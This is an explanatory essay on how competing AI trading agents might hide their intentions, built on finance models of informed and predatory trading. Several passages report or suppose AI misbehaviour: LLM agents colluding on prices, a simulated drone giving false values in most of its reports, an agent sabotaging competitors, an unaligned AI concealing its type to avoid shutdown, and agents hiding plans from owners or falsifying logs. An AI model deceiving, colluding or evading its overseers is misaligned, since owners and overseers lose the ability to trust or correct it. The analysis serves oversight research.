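# Strategic Concealment of Intentions Among Competing AI Agents: Lessons from Finance

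## What it means for a competing agent to hide its intentions

An agent strategically conceals its intentions when it chooses its behaviour so that others learn less about what it will do and why. Poker players, armies and firms bidding for a contract all do this. Financial traders have a particular reason to, because anyone who can tell that a large purchase is coming can buy first and sell to the purchaser at a higher price. Economists have studied how traders hide their intentions, how others detect them, and how market rules affect both.

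AI agents now face the same problem. An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal with little human input at each step. A language-model agent is one built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. When several agents buy, sell, bid or negotiate where others can watch, each can profit by predicting the others and lose if the others predict it. The person responsible for each agent also needs to know what it is trying to do.

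Such agents already trade for people. In May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a separate trading account. Its launch terms allow an agent to place orders without the customer's input on each one (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents, so the customer has to check them. In September the company reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, though this figure counts tool use, not trades (Robinhood, 2026). It also announced agents inside its own app, which by default need the customer's approval for each trade. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) put the number of potential users in the millions. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and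 Bybit have added similar features.

Professional traders expect slower change in their own work. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. So most of these new agents probably handle small sums for individuals. People and conventional trading algorithms still handle most of the large orders that rivals are keenest to detect.

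### An agent that must buy computing time

Suppose a small AI company needs, by the end of the month, 200,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. It hires a firm whose AI agent will do the buying. The market is thin, with few sellers who each offer only a little at a time. Rival agents, buying for other clients, can see every purchase as it happens. The firm wants a truthful account of its agent's plan.

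The example is invented, but the market for computing time really is thin. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, sought public views on contracts tied to the price of computing power. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the commission understands the market to be fragmented, with prices forming mainly in opaque deals between two parties. Another law firm, Baker Botts, noted the commission's concern that computing time may not be standardised, or liquid enough for large amounts to be traded easily without moving the price. CME Group, an exchange operator, had hoped to launch futures on GPU rental prices as soon as early October 2026, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that it would not have approval by then. Rivals today see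 less than the example lets them see, because buyers and sellers of computing time do not publicly report most of their deals.

Rivals in the example learn from **order flow**, the stream of buy and sell orders reaching a market. What they learn costs the client money through **price impact**, which is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it. Suppose the price starts at $2.00 an hour and rises by 2 cents for every 10,000 hours bought. Buying all 200,000 hours takes the price to $2.40. The client pays an average of $2.20 an hour, so price impact costs it $40,000 even if nobody reacts.

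If a rival guesses the client's need after the agent has bought its first 50,000 hours, and quickly buys 50,000 hours itself, each of the agent's remaining 150,000 hours costs 10 cents more, or $15,000 in all. If the rival can resell its hours once the agent has finished, and sales lower the price at the same rate that purchases raise it, the rival's profit is also $15,000. Economists call this predatory trading.

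Some buyers are **informed traders**, who have private information about what the asset is worth, so whoever sells to them tends to get too low a price. Others are **noise traders**, whose orders carry no information about value, such as a university topping up its usual allowance of GPU hours. Sellers who cannot tell the two apart raise their prices a little after any purchase. Noise traders' orders therefore help hide those of informed traders, and the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model shows how much an informed trader should buy given this cover. The agent in the example may have no private information about value, but it still pays the higher prices because its orders look the same as an informed trader's.

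An agent can make its intentions harder to infer by using a **mixed strategy**, which means choosing its actions partly at random. Suppose the agent has a large order to fill on half of all mornings and a small one on the rest. If it buys before nine o'clock only on large-order mornings, a single early purchase reveals that the order is large. If it buys early on 60% of large-order mornings and 40% of small-order ones, a rival who sees an early purchase can raise its estimate of the chance of a large order only from 50% to 60%. If the two percentages are equal, the rival learns nothing from the timing. The agent does this without lying or placing fake orders, but it sometimes has to buy at a worse time than it would have liked.

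### Four things to hide

An agent's **intention** is what it is going to do and why. That takes in four things which can leak separately:

- its goal, which in the example is to meet the client's need at the lowest total cost;
- its plan, perhaps to buy 10,000 hours each working morning from whichever seller is cheapest;
- a need it must meet, here the 200,000 hours and the deadline;
- the private information it acts on, such as early word that a large seller is about to withdraw capacity.

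Rivals who learn an agent's plan know when to act before it does. Revealing a need does more lasting damage, because rivals then know the agent cannot walk away, and changing the plan won't fix that. Private information loses its value once others trade on it. A goal is the least precise of the four, but an observer who knows it can predict what the agent will do in new situations.

An observer can also see an agent's action without knowing the reason for it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three language-model agents competed for a single GPU. The GPU was cheap for 20 hours, but the agents' jobs needed 30. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue, and a broadcast told everyone when this happened. In four of six trials, the agent that went first used this power, but never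 for the agent already next in line. The logs recorded different reasons for the same move. Sometimes the agent wanted an ally to share the remaining cheap hours with. Elsewhere it reasoned, "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me." Six trials are too few to show how common either motive is, but an observer who saw only the broadcast could not have told an alliance from sabotage.

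Saying that software has intentions need not imply that it has an inner life. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions of belief, intention and deception that refer only to an agent's behaviour.

### Concealment, deception, privacy and opacity

**Concealment** means choosing actions or messages so that an observer learns less about one's intention. It does not require a false statement. **Deception** means causing an observer to hold a false belief, by statement or by action. An agent that splits its 200,000 hours into small purchases is concealing its intention. If it first sells a few hours in public so that rivals think it is a seller, it is deceiving them without saying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives an older example of deception by action, from Kant, in which a man packs a bag as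 though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

Philosophers disagree about whether hiding information counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as "negative deception" to stop someone acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding a page of the newspaper. James Mahon replies that this only keeps the person ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise separates deception from withholding information. Many philosophers also hold that deception must be intentional. That condition is hard to apply to software, because its misleading behaviour may result from training without anyone having planned it.

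*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) includes a small game that shows why the dispute matters. An AI is either aligned with a human's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help (S = 1) or not (S = −1). The human then leaves it running (T = 1) or shuts it down (T = −1). The AI's payoff is V × S + 10 × T, and the human's is V × T. An unaligned AI loses 2 points by helping but gets 20 more points if it is left running than if it is shut down. So both types help, the human leaves both running, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

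The human in this game believes nothing false, because the chance that the AI is unaligned is 50% both before and after it helps. This makes it concealment in the narrow sense. Ward and colleagues still find an incentive to deceive, because the AI gains by influencing the human's choice and the human would have chosen differently if they had seen the AI's type. They deliberately made their definition broad, with safety-critical uses in mind. The narrow definition seems better for rivals, since traders have no duty to explain themselves to competitors, but for someone who must decide whether to switch the system off, being left at 50% is already a failure.

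Privacy and opacity can also leave an observer ignorant, even when the agent makes no effort to hide. A confidentiality rule, for example, may keep the client's name off the public record. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists several sources of opacity. An agent has read material that its supervisor has not, nobody can easily interpret the numerical parameters that drive its behaviour, and its explanations may come after the fact, while the reasoning itself is not visible. A useful test is whether the agent would behave differently if nobody were watching. If it would not, the cause is privacy or opacity rather than concealment. The test is hard to apply because the same behaviour can have different motives. An agent might split its order to avoid notice, or to give sellers time to find more capacity.

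### Rivals, counterparties and overseers

An agent in a market has three audiences. Rivals compete with it for the same thing. Counterparties, such as the sellers of GPU hours, make deals with it. An **overseer** is whoever is responsible for checking the agent: its owner, its developer, a platform or a regulator.

A counterparty most wants to know the highest price the agent will pay. Huang and colleagues tested this with a supplier agent and a purchaser agent that bargained for up to ten rounds. In one version, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser would pay at most 120. When the supplier knew that ceiling, it captured 56% of the 80-point gap, for a price of about 85. In a second version, with a cost of 70 and a ceiling of 150, it captured 68%. Partial knowledge had less consistent effects. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry slightly lowered the supplier's share in the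 first version and raised it in the second. When the supplier in the second version knew about the urgency and the lack of other suppliers, but not the ceiling, the two agents almost never reached a deal. Each condition had only a few runs, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, the experiment gives a purchaser a reason to hide its ceiling, and a purchaser whose needs leak can lose the deal as well as pay more.

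One action or message often reaches all three audiences. When the agent buys 10,000 hours, the purchase is a deal for the seller, a clue for rivals and an entry in the owner's records. Suppose the agent also tells the seller, "That is the highest I can go." Two hardened negotiators expect such statements from each other, and on Carson's account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither vouches for their truth. The seller may therefore form no false belief. But an owner who later reads the transcript without knowing the custom may take the sentence as a fact about the client's budget.

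Whether the overseer is misled depends largely on what else it can see. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one simulated drone knew the value of every cell on a map and told a second drone what the target cells were worth. The first drone's instructions were to put the team's score first and its own second. It gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, with at least one false report in each of the eight runs. The second drone could not check the values, but the experimenters had the true map and could count every false report.

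Likewise, if the owner of the agent buying computing time sees only the purchases that rivals see, randomised buying hides the agent's plan from the owner as well as from rivals. The owner can avoid this by checking something that rivals cannot see, such as the client's instructions, the agent's reasoning or a confidential report. This works only if the agent has no reason to falsify that material. It might have a reason if it expects the material to leak, or if a true account would show that it had broken a rule.

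### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Finance researchers have studied for decades when it is profitable to hide intentions from competitors. To learn when this also hides them from overseers, we need evidence about what overseers can see and whether agents tell them the truth, which market data mostly don't show.

Economists can derive exactly when hiding intentions is profitable, given assumptions about what each trader knows and wants. Researchers can test those predictions against records of trades made with real money, but they have to infer intentions from orders, which traders try to prevent. Changes in market rules help researchers identify cause and effect. For example, if an exchange stops showing who placed each order, they can compare trading before and after the change.

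In a simulation, the researcher sets the agent's goal and so knows what there is to hide, but the simulated world is much simpler than any market. Researchers can also experiment on language-model agents, the kind of system now in use, but small changes in wording can alter the results. Huang and colleagues had three seller agents set prices over ten rounds. They found collusion in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when they added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking persona. Incidents outside the laboratory show what agents do when the consequences are real, but they come to light only when somebody notices, so they are a poor guide to how often agents conceal things successfully.

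## Theory: how traders with private information hide it

Private information has the most exact theory of the four things an agent may want to hide. Suppose the agent buying GPU hours hears early that a large seller is about to withdraw, so that hours now priced at $2.00 will soon be worth $2.04. It can profit by buying before the news spreads, but a seller who guesses why it is buying will ask for $2.04 at once. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, calculated how much a trader in this position should buy and how much of its information the purchase reveals. Most of the later models in this section change one feature of his. All of these models concern a trader who can stop whenever it likes, not one who must fill an order.

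### A single order

Kyle's market has three kinds of participant. One trader knows what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every order, see only the total of all orders and set a single price for it. Competition keeps their average profit at zero, so the price is their best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

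Prices are measured relative to the starting price, and v is the true value minus the starting price. It averages zero and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σᵥ. The noise traders' combined order, u, also averages zero and has standard deviation σᵤ. The informed trader sees v but not u, and chooses an order x. Positive orders are purchases and negative orders are sales.

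Suppose the market makers raise the price in proportion to the total order:

p = λ(x + u)

Here λ is the price impact of one unit. Since u averages zero, the trader expects to pay λx per unit and to earn x(v − λx). A bigger order earns the margin on more units but shrinks the margin. The best order is

x = v / 2λ

and at that size the trader expects to push the price exactly halfway to the true value.

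The market makers can work this out too. They know the trader's order is some multiple β of v, with β = 1/2λ, but they can't see how much of the total came from the trader. For normally distributed quantities, the best estimate of v is the total order multiplied by the covariance of v with the total and divided by the variance of the total. Their λ must therefore satisfy

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

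The only positive values that satisfy both conditions are β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ). The trader's average profit is then σᵤσᵥ/2. The noise traders pay all of it, because the market makers break even.

In the GPU example, suppose the value of an hour typically differs from the going price by 4 cents and noise traders' orders are typically around 10,000 hours. Then λ is 2 cents per 10,000 hours, the price impact assumed in the first section. An agent that knows an hour is worth $2.04 should buy 10,000 hours, expect to pay $2.02 an hour, and make $200.

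The trader's order has variance β²σᵥ², which equals σᵤ², so the order is typically as large as the noise. Half the variation in the total therefore comes from information and half from noise, which lets the market makers remove exactly half of their uncertainty about v. (Uncertainty here means the variance of v given everything an observer has seen.) The price would be just as informative with more noise traders, because the trader would increase its order to match. If σᵤ doubled, the trader would double its order and earn twice as much, and the market makers would still remove half of their uncertainty.

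This trader hides without randomising, so anyone who knew v could predict its order exactly. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, a textbook chapter, explains why randomising would not help. If the trader adds a random amount z to its order, it loses λ times the variance of z on average, because it sometimes buys too much and sometimes too little. It gains nothing in return, since the market makers cannot see that it has added noise and so do not change λ. With both standard deviations set to 1, noise with a variance of 0.5 would cost the trader 0.25, half its expected profit.

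### Spreading the trade over time

A trader who can trade twice has a reason to trade less in the first round, because what the first order reveals makes the second less profitable. From here on, σᵥ and σᵤ both equal 1, and each round has a new noise order. A profit of 1 is then worth $400 in the GPU example.

The calculation runs backwards. Let R be the uncertainty left after the first round. The second round is the last, so it is the single-order problem again with R in place of the original variance. Its price impact is λ₂ = √R/2, and the trader can expect to earn (v − p₁)²/2√R from it, where p₁ is the first price. In the first round the trader therefore chooses x to maximise

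x(v − λ₁x) + [(v − λ₁x)² + λ₁²] / 2√R

The first term is profit now. The second is profit later, which shrinks as p₁ approaches v. If the first order is βv, the market makers' estimates give λ₁ = β/(1 + β²) and R = 1/(1 + β²). Write s² for the share of uncertainty that the first round removes, so that R = 1 − s². Setting the slope of the trader's objective to zero then leaves a cubic equation:

s³ − 2s² − s + 1 = 0

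The root between 0 and 1 is s ≈ 0.555, so the first round removes about 31% of the uncertainty and leaves R ≈ 0.69. In that round the trader orders about 0.67v, a third less than if it could trade only once. It earns 0.46 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, or about 0.88 in all.

Kyle also made the trading rounds increasingly frequent while holding the total amount of noise trading fixed. In the limit, the price absorbs information at a constant rate and reaches the true value just as trading ends, and the informed trader earns exactly twice what it would in a single auction. At any moment its orders are tiny compared with the noise, but they keep going in the same direction, while the noise traders' orders have no pattern. A rival with good records could look for this persistence.

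This patience depends on being the only trader with the information. Vives reports a result by Holden and Subrahmanyam that when several traders know the same value, each rushes to trade before the others, and as rounds become frequent the price absorbs the information almost immediately. When traders hold different pieces of information, as in a model by Foster and Viswanathan, they may instead wait for one another to reveal something. So competition does not always reward hiding. Ten agents that all bought the same news feed would gain little from trading slowly, while ten that had each done their own research might be very cautious.

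### When every order becomes public

The market makers described so far see only the total of all orders. In the United States, however, company insiders such as executives and large shareholders must report their trades after making them. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds such a rule to Kyle's model by requiring the trader to publish each order before the next round begins.

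A predictable first order can no longer be part of an equilibrium. Suppose everyone believes that the trader's first order equals v. If the trader publishes an order of 1, the market makers conclude that v is 1 and that no private information remains, so they will buy or sell any quantity at a price of 1. But when v is 1, the trader can order 0.9 in the first round instead. The market makers then conclude that v is 0.9 and offer unlimited quantities at that price, and the trader makes 0.1 on every unit it then buys. A similar deviation is profitable if everyone believes that the order is some other fixed multiple of v. Observers who understand this will not believe that the order reveals v exactly, and for them to be right, the order must depend on something other than v.

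So the trader adds noise. Let its first order be βv + z, where z is a random number drawn from a normal distribution. After seeing the published order, observers estimate v as γx, where γ measures how far one unit of published order moves their estimate. Over both rounds, a trader who places order x can expect

x(v − λ₁x) + (v − γx)² / 4λ₂

A trader will leave its order partly to chance only if every possible order earns the same expected profit. The coefficients on x² and xv in that profit must therefore both be zero. The first condition requires λ₁ = γ²/(4λ₂) and the second requires γ = 2λ₂, which together give λ₁ = λ₂ and γ = 2λ₁.

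Observers who see the trader's order itself form their estimates using γ = β/Var(x). The market makers, who set the first price from a total that includes the noise traders' orders, use λ₁ = β/(Var(x) + 1). For γ to be twice λ₁, Var(x) must equal 1, so the trader's order must vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders. Then γ = β, and the uncertainty left after publication is R = 1 − β². The last round is again a single-order problem, with λ₂ = √R/2. Since β = 2λ₂, it equals √R, so β² = 1 − β² = ½. Half the variance of the first order therefore comes from information and half from noise the trader adds. Price impact is 0.35 in both rounds, and total expected profit is 0.71.

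| Two rounds, all variances 1 | Orders stay private | Orders published |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's expected total profit | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Price impact, first and second round | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Uncertainty after the first price | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty when the second round begins | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Invented noise in the first order | none | half its variance |

As its supporters would want, the rule leaves observers better informed by the start of the second round, reduces noise traders' losses, and lowers the insider's profits. It also introduces deliberate noise. Between the first trade and its publication, this noise leaves observers less informed than they would be if nobody published anything, with uncertainty of 0.75 instead of 0.69.

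Because half the variance in the first order comes from noise, that order is in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. For example, a trader who knows the asset is underpriced may begin by selling it. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. The distinction matches the difference between concealment and deception, at least for observers who understand the game, because they know how much noise to expect and their estimates are right on average. But a single wrong-way sale still moves their estimate away from the truth. A regulator who sees only that sale and the later purchases can't easily tell whether the trader was randomising or trying to push the price down.

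The trader's order is βv + z, where z is a random draw. The published record leaves half the uncertainty about v, but an overseer who also had the trader's private log of the draws could subtract z and recover v exactly. The model does not include an overseer or explain why a trader would keep an honest log.

The more rounds there are, the less information the early orders contain. In Vives's statement of the general solution, with T rounds, the share of noise in the order at round t is (T − t)/(T − t + 1). With ten rounds, the trader's first order is nine-tenths noise. The last order contains no noise, because the trader has no later rounds in which to use its private information.

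Once orders are public, the trader gains nothing by splitting its order. By the same formulas, a single round containing both rounds' noise traders would have noise of variance 2 and would earn the trader √2/2, or about 0.71, the same as trading over two rounds. This holds for any number of rounds, so publishing orders removes the whole gain from trading gradually, which was half the trader's profit in Kyle's continuous market.

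### Rivals who see the order imperfectly

Rivals rarely see a published list of someone's trades and more often have to estimate them roughly. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, modelled this by adding rivals who know nothing about the asset but, after the informed trader's first order has gone through, get a signal equal to that order plus an error. The rivals then trade alongside the informed trader in the second round. **Back-running** means inferring a trader's information from its past orders and then trading in the same direction.

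The rivals harm the trader by competing with it. If the trader knows the asset is underpriced and ten rivals have inferred this from its first order, all eleven buy in the second round, and the price rises before the trader has bought what it wanted. The trader can prevent some of this by adding noise to its first order, as under public disclosure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurately the rivals observe the order. If their signals are very poor, the errors in those signals already hide the order, and extra noise would only cost the trader money.

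In a draft of *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2016) considered a case with one informed trader, one rival and equal noise trading in both rounds. They found that the trader randomises its first order only if the standard deviation of the rival's error in observing that order is below √(√17 − 4)/2 times, or about 17.5% of, the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. In the GPU example, the rival would have to know the agent's first purchase to within about 1,750 hours, which is a demanding requirement. Even if a single rival observes the purchase exactly, the noise the agent adds makes up only about 8% of the variance of its first order.

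More rivals make randomising much more likely. Solving Yang and Zhu's general condition for one informed trader, with equal noise in both rounds, gives a threshold of 0.44 for two rivals, 0.81 for five and about 1.2 for ten. With ten rivals, the agent would randomise even if each could see its purchase only to within 12,000 hours, which is more than it typically buys.

Yang and Zhu fit the model to a stock market with ten rivals, because a study of large orders in Sweden had data on ten high-frequency trading firms. They treat each round as half a trading day, set the stock's yearly volatility at 30%, and give the noise traders' orders a standard deviation of one million shares per half-day. They try 4, 100 and 10,000 informed traders, each with a separate piece of the information. In all three cases, randomising begins when the errors in the rivals' signals fall below about one million shares.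 Total noise trading in such a stock is about 1.6 million shares a day, so even quite inaccurate signals would be enough to make randomising worthwhile. Yang and Zhu conclude that randomising is likely in practice. They infer this from what would be profitable, and trading records would be needed to show whether traders actually do it.

#### When better signals make rivals poorer

When there are enough rivals, they earn less as they see more clearly. The figures below come from solving Yang and Zhu's formulas for one informed trader and ten rivals, with all other variances set to 1.

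| Standard deviation of rivals' error | Noise as share of first order's variance | Trader's profit | All ten rivals' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 0.682 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.677 | 0.071 |
| 0 (they see the order exactly) | 45% | 0.681 | 0.056 |

When the signal goes from rough to perfect, the rivals' joint profit falls by 40%, while the trader's profit hardly changes. The gain goes to the noise traders, because their trades move the price less.

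Yang and Zhu explain this with two opposing effects. More precise signals make rivals tougher competitors in the second round, but they also lead the trader to add more noise to its first order. Only the trader knows what that noise was, so it can trade against the mistakes the noise causes rivals to make. The first few rivals account for most of the profit the trader loses to competition, while each extra rival adds more mistaken orders to exploit. Near-perfect signals therefore hurt the trader when it has few rivals and help it when it has many. With equal noise in both rounds, their conditions imply that a small improvement to an already excellent signal lowers rivals' profits when there are four or more of them, and raises the trader's profit when there are six or more. Rivals with perfect signals also all reach the same estimate, which probably makes them compete harder with one another.

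The result applies when everyone's signals improve together. A single rival who secretly bought better data would still gain, because the trader would not know to add more noise. All ten rivals can therefore have good reason to buy detection software and still end up poorer than if none had.

Public disclosure is the extreme case of the same model. As the number of rivals with perfect signals grows, noise approaches half of the first order's variance and the trader's profit approaches 0.71, the same figures as in Huddart and colleagues' model. When rivals are few, it makes a large difference to everyone else whether orders are read privately or publicly. With a single rival who sees the order perfectly, the market's uncertainty after the first round is 0.77, compared with 0.69 without a rival, because the trader holds back and adds noise while the rival keeps what it has learned to itself.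 The rival's presence lowers the market's uncertainty only after the second round, to 0.27 from 0.35. In the draft, Yang and Zhu also let both sides choose how much to spend on information. When reading orders becomes cheaper, the trader does less research into what the asset is worth.

#### What randomising looks like in practice

In the models, the trader adds a single random number to its order. Someone filling a large order over a day or a month can also use irregular order sizes, irregular gaps between orders and changes of speed, which Yang and Zhu mention. Their example of what to avoid is an algorithm that splits 50,000 shares into 500 orders of 100 and sends one every second. Each order is small enough to disappear among the noise, but the sequence is easy to spot. The plan suggested earlier for the GPU agent, 10,000 hours every working morning, has the same weakness.

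A rival can also learn about an agent's order without observing the agent, so the agent cannot prevent this by hiding its name. If the total of all orders is public and the rival knows the noise traders' orders, it can subtract them from the total to find the rest. In the GPU market, a broker that handles the universities' routine purchases could work out how much of the day's buying came from others.

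Yang and Zhu use this point to estimate the value of handling orders from American retail investors, whom they treat as the noise traders. Brokers commonly sell the right to fill these orders. In the model, firms that use the orders to infer what institutions are doing earn between 0.05% and 0.3% of the value of retail trading, or roughly $2.5 billion to $15 billion a year. Yang and Zhu describe the model as "extremely stylized", so the estimate suggests only that the leak could be large.

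### New information, fear of risk and other limits

The trader in these models receives private information only once, at the start. Most real traders keep learning new things, as would an agent with a live source of news. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the rule that every order becomes public but let new private information arrive in each round. They found that the trader treats information much as a household treats income. The trader can save some information for later by hiding it behind noise, but cannot borrow against information that has yet to arrive.

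The trader therefore adds noise to its orders when it expects to learn less in future, and stops when it expects to learn a lot. Suppose there are two rounds of trading and the first piece of information has variance 1. If no more information is coming, half the variance of the first order is noise, as before. If a second piece with variance one half will arrive, the share falls to a quarter. If the second piece has a variance of at least 1, the trader adds no noise, and its published order reveals everything it knew. The trick that broke the predictable equilibrium no longer works, because the market makers know that the trader will have learned something new by the second round and so will not sell it unlimited quantities at a fixed price. Yan and colleagues also find that a trader unsure how much it will learn holds back more of its information for later, just as a household saves more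 when it is unsure of next year's wages.

This result seems the most useful for guessing which AI agents would randomise. An agent with a single valuable secret has a strong reason to randomise, while one that learns something new every hour has much less. In the same paper, committing in advance to a certain amount of noise gains the trader nothing when orders become fully public, but can be worth something when observers see orders only imperfectly. In the latter case, an operator who could credibly publish its agent's randomising rule might profit from doing so.

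The trader in Huddart and colleagues' model cares only about its average profit. Buffa, in a 2013 paper that Yang and Zhu summarise, made the insider risk-averse. This insider still randomises when it has to disclose its trades, but disclosure can leave prices less informative because the insider trades less aggressively. Part of the reason may be how quickly a risk-averse insider trades when it doesn't have to disclose. *Robust Trading for Ambiguity-averse Insiders* finds that, with no disclosure rule, an insider who behaves like a risk-averse one trades more aggressively and reveals its information faster than one who cares only about average profit. If disclosure slows such an insider down, observers can lose more from the delay than they gain from reading the orders. The finding that forced disclosure informs observers therefore depends on the trader's attitude to risk, which an outsider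 may not know. An AI agent's attitude to risk may depend on how its developer trained it or what its owner told it.

A risk-averse insider might also choose to reveal some information before trading. In *Information-Hedging Disclosures and Insider Trading*, this disclosure makes the size of the insider's advantage less variable and gives the insider more flexibility to trade. The price also comes to reflect the disclosed information, which exposes the insider to a different risk.

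Yang and Zhu could solve their model only for two rounds. In the draft they expected traders to randomise under a wider range of conditions if there were more rounds, because traders would have more future profit to protect, but they could not prove it. The claim that traders don't add noise without disclosure also depends on market makers seeing only the total of all orders. Vives describes a model by Back and Baruch in which dealers see each order separately. The informed trader randomises between trading and waiting, and sometimes trades against its own information, even though nobody publishes its orders afterwards.

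The weakest assumption is probably that noise traders keep trading the same amounts whatever happens, even though they lose money in every version of the model. If they could leave or wait for a better moment, the informed trader would lose its cover when it needed it most. In a thin market such as the one for GPU hours, a few universities changing their habits might be enough to remove that cover.

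Finally, everyone in these models knows how much noise to expect and works out the best response to it. Researchers have since put language-model agents into Kyle's market, where the agents have to find a strategy without being given the equations. An agent that has only read about the advantages of being unpredictable may add too much noise, too little, or noise in a pattern that a rival can learn.

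## Theory: how rivals exploit a trader who must trade

Unlike the traders in the previous section, who could stop whenever they liked, the agent that needs 200,000 GPU hours by the end of the month has to keep buying. A rival who knows this can profit without knowing what an hour is worth. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models this problem for a trader that has to sell, for instance because it bought with borrowed money and the lender wants the money back. An agent that has to buy faces the same problem in reverse.

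### A forced sale

In the model, a few large traders own part of an asset, and long-term investors such as pension funds own the rest. On average the asset will pay μ in the end, but long-term investors will hold more of it now only at a lower price. If the total supply is S and the large traders together hold X, the price is

p = μ − λ(S − X)

so each unit that a large trader sells lowers the price by λ. In Kyle's model, λ came from the market makers' estimates of how much an informed trader knew. Here it is a fixed number, and the rivals' only advantage is that they know who has to sell.

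Each large trader can hold at most x̄ units because its capital is limited. Without this limit, large traders would buy until the price reached μ, and a forced sale would hurt nobody. Large traders also can't trade arbitrarily fast, so a rival can't sell everything in the instant before the troubled trader starts selling.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, two large traders each hold 8 units and can hold up to 10. With μ = 140, S = 40 and λ = 1, the price starts at 116. One trader then has to sell all 8 of its units, and the other finds out.

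If the rival did nothing, the sale would push the price from 116 to 108. The seller would get an average of 112 a unit, or 896 in all. But the rival does better by selling its own 8 units at the same time and speed. The price then falls to 100, so the seller averages only 108 a unit and gets 864. After the seller finishes, the rival buys 10 units and the price recovers to 110.

The rival sells its 8 units for 864, then buys 10 at an average price of 105, or 1,050 in all, for a net cost of 186. If it had waited for the seller to finish and then bought 2 units as the price rose from 108 to 110, it would have paid 218. Predation saves it 32, the same amount the seller loses. The long-term investors break even because they buy the extra units on the way down and sell them back at the same prices on the way up.

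The rival knows the price will end up at 110, but it keeps selling below that. It sells its last unit for about 101 and buys it back for 100.50. Its profit comes from the seller's price impact, not its own, which is how Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predation from manipulation. The rival doesn't have to deceive anyone; it only needs to know about the sale. People who change employers can take such knowledge with them. When UBS Warburg proposed to take over Enron's traders without their positions, opponents objected that the traders effectively knew what was in Enron's trading book.

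### Rivals with room to buy

Several rivals do less damage than one rival of the same total size. Each wants to buy back before the others, so they stop selling sooner. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets with 3, 9 and 27 large traders, with the same combined holdings and capacity and a third of the traders in trouble in each. By their formula, the price drops 3.3 below its eventual level with 3 traders, 0.8 with 9 and 0.3 with 27. The rivals would earn more if they agreed to keep selling until the troubled traders had finished.

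Rivals may also have so much unused capital that they start buying immediately. With one seller and two rivals, this happens when each trader holds less than half of its limit. The figures below come from solving the model for that case, with a limit of 10 units per trader and λ = 1.

| Units each trader holds | What each rival does | Seller's average price if nobody knows | Seller's average price if rivals know |
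|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Buys at once | 2.0 below the starting price | 5.0 above |
| 6 | Sells 1 unit, then buys | 3.0 below | 0.7 below |
| 8 | Sells 3 units, then buys | 4.0 below | 5.8 below |

A seller in this market gains when rivals discover the sale if each trader holds less than about 7.1 units, and loses if each holds more. The third column assumes, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen do, that rivals do not trade during a secret sale. Rivals with room to buy might have bought anyway, so the table probably overstates how much the seller gains when they know about the sale.

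In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, traders who can choose how much to hold beforehand keep little spare capacity to buy more. With three traders and a 10% chance that one of them will get into trouble, each holds 9.67 units out of a possible 10, or 9.5 if a troubled trader's position will become public. Idle capital could be earning a profit elsewhere, so traders keep some in reserve only if a crisis will sometimes make doing so profitable. Any equilibrium therefore includes some predation. This argument applies to traders who are all chasing the same opportunity, whereas a data-centre owner may have idle chips simply because a customer left.

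### How distress spreads, and who should know about it

A predator can also force another trader to sell, then exploit that sale. Suppose a third trader has borrowed against its holdings, and its lender will force it to sell if the price drops below 105. The quiet sale in the first example takes the price only to 108, but the predatory one takes it to 100, which would force the third trader to sell and push the price down further.

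Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the more traders everyone expects to fail, the more wealth each trader needs to survive. In one of their cases, a single trader's loss causes three others to fail that would otherwise have been safe. The same losses also allow an equilibrium in which only the first trader fails. The traders' expectations determine which equilibrium occurs, so a rumour about someone's finances could be enough to cause the worse one.

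They take this as an argument against very strict disclosure rules. A fund that must publish its positions is easier to prey on, which helps explain why large hedge funds are secretive and spread their business across several brokers. If a fund must disclose, they suggest that it report general characteristics of its portfolio instead of specific positions, or report after a delay. They also suggest sharing the information with as many people as possible, because many predators do less harm than a few.

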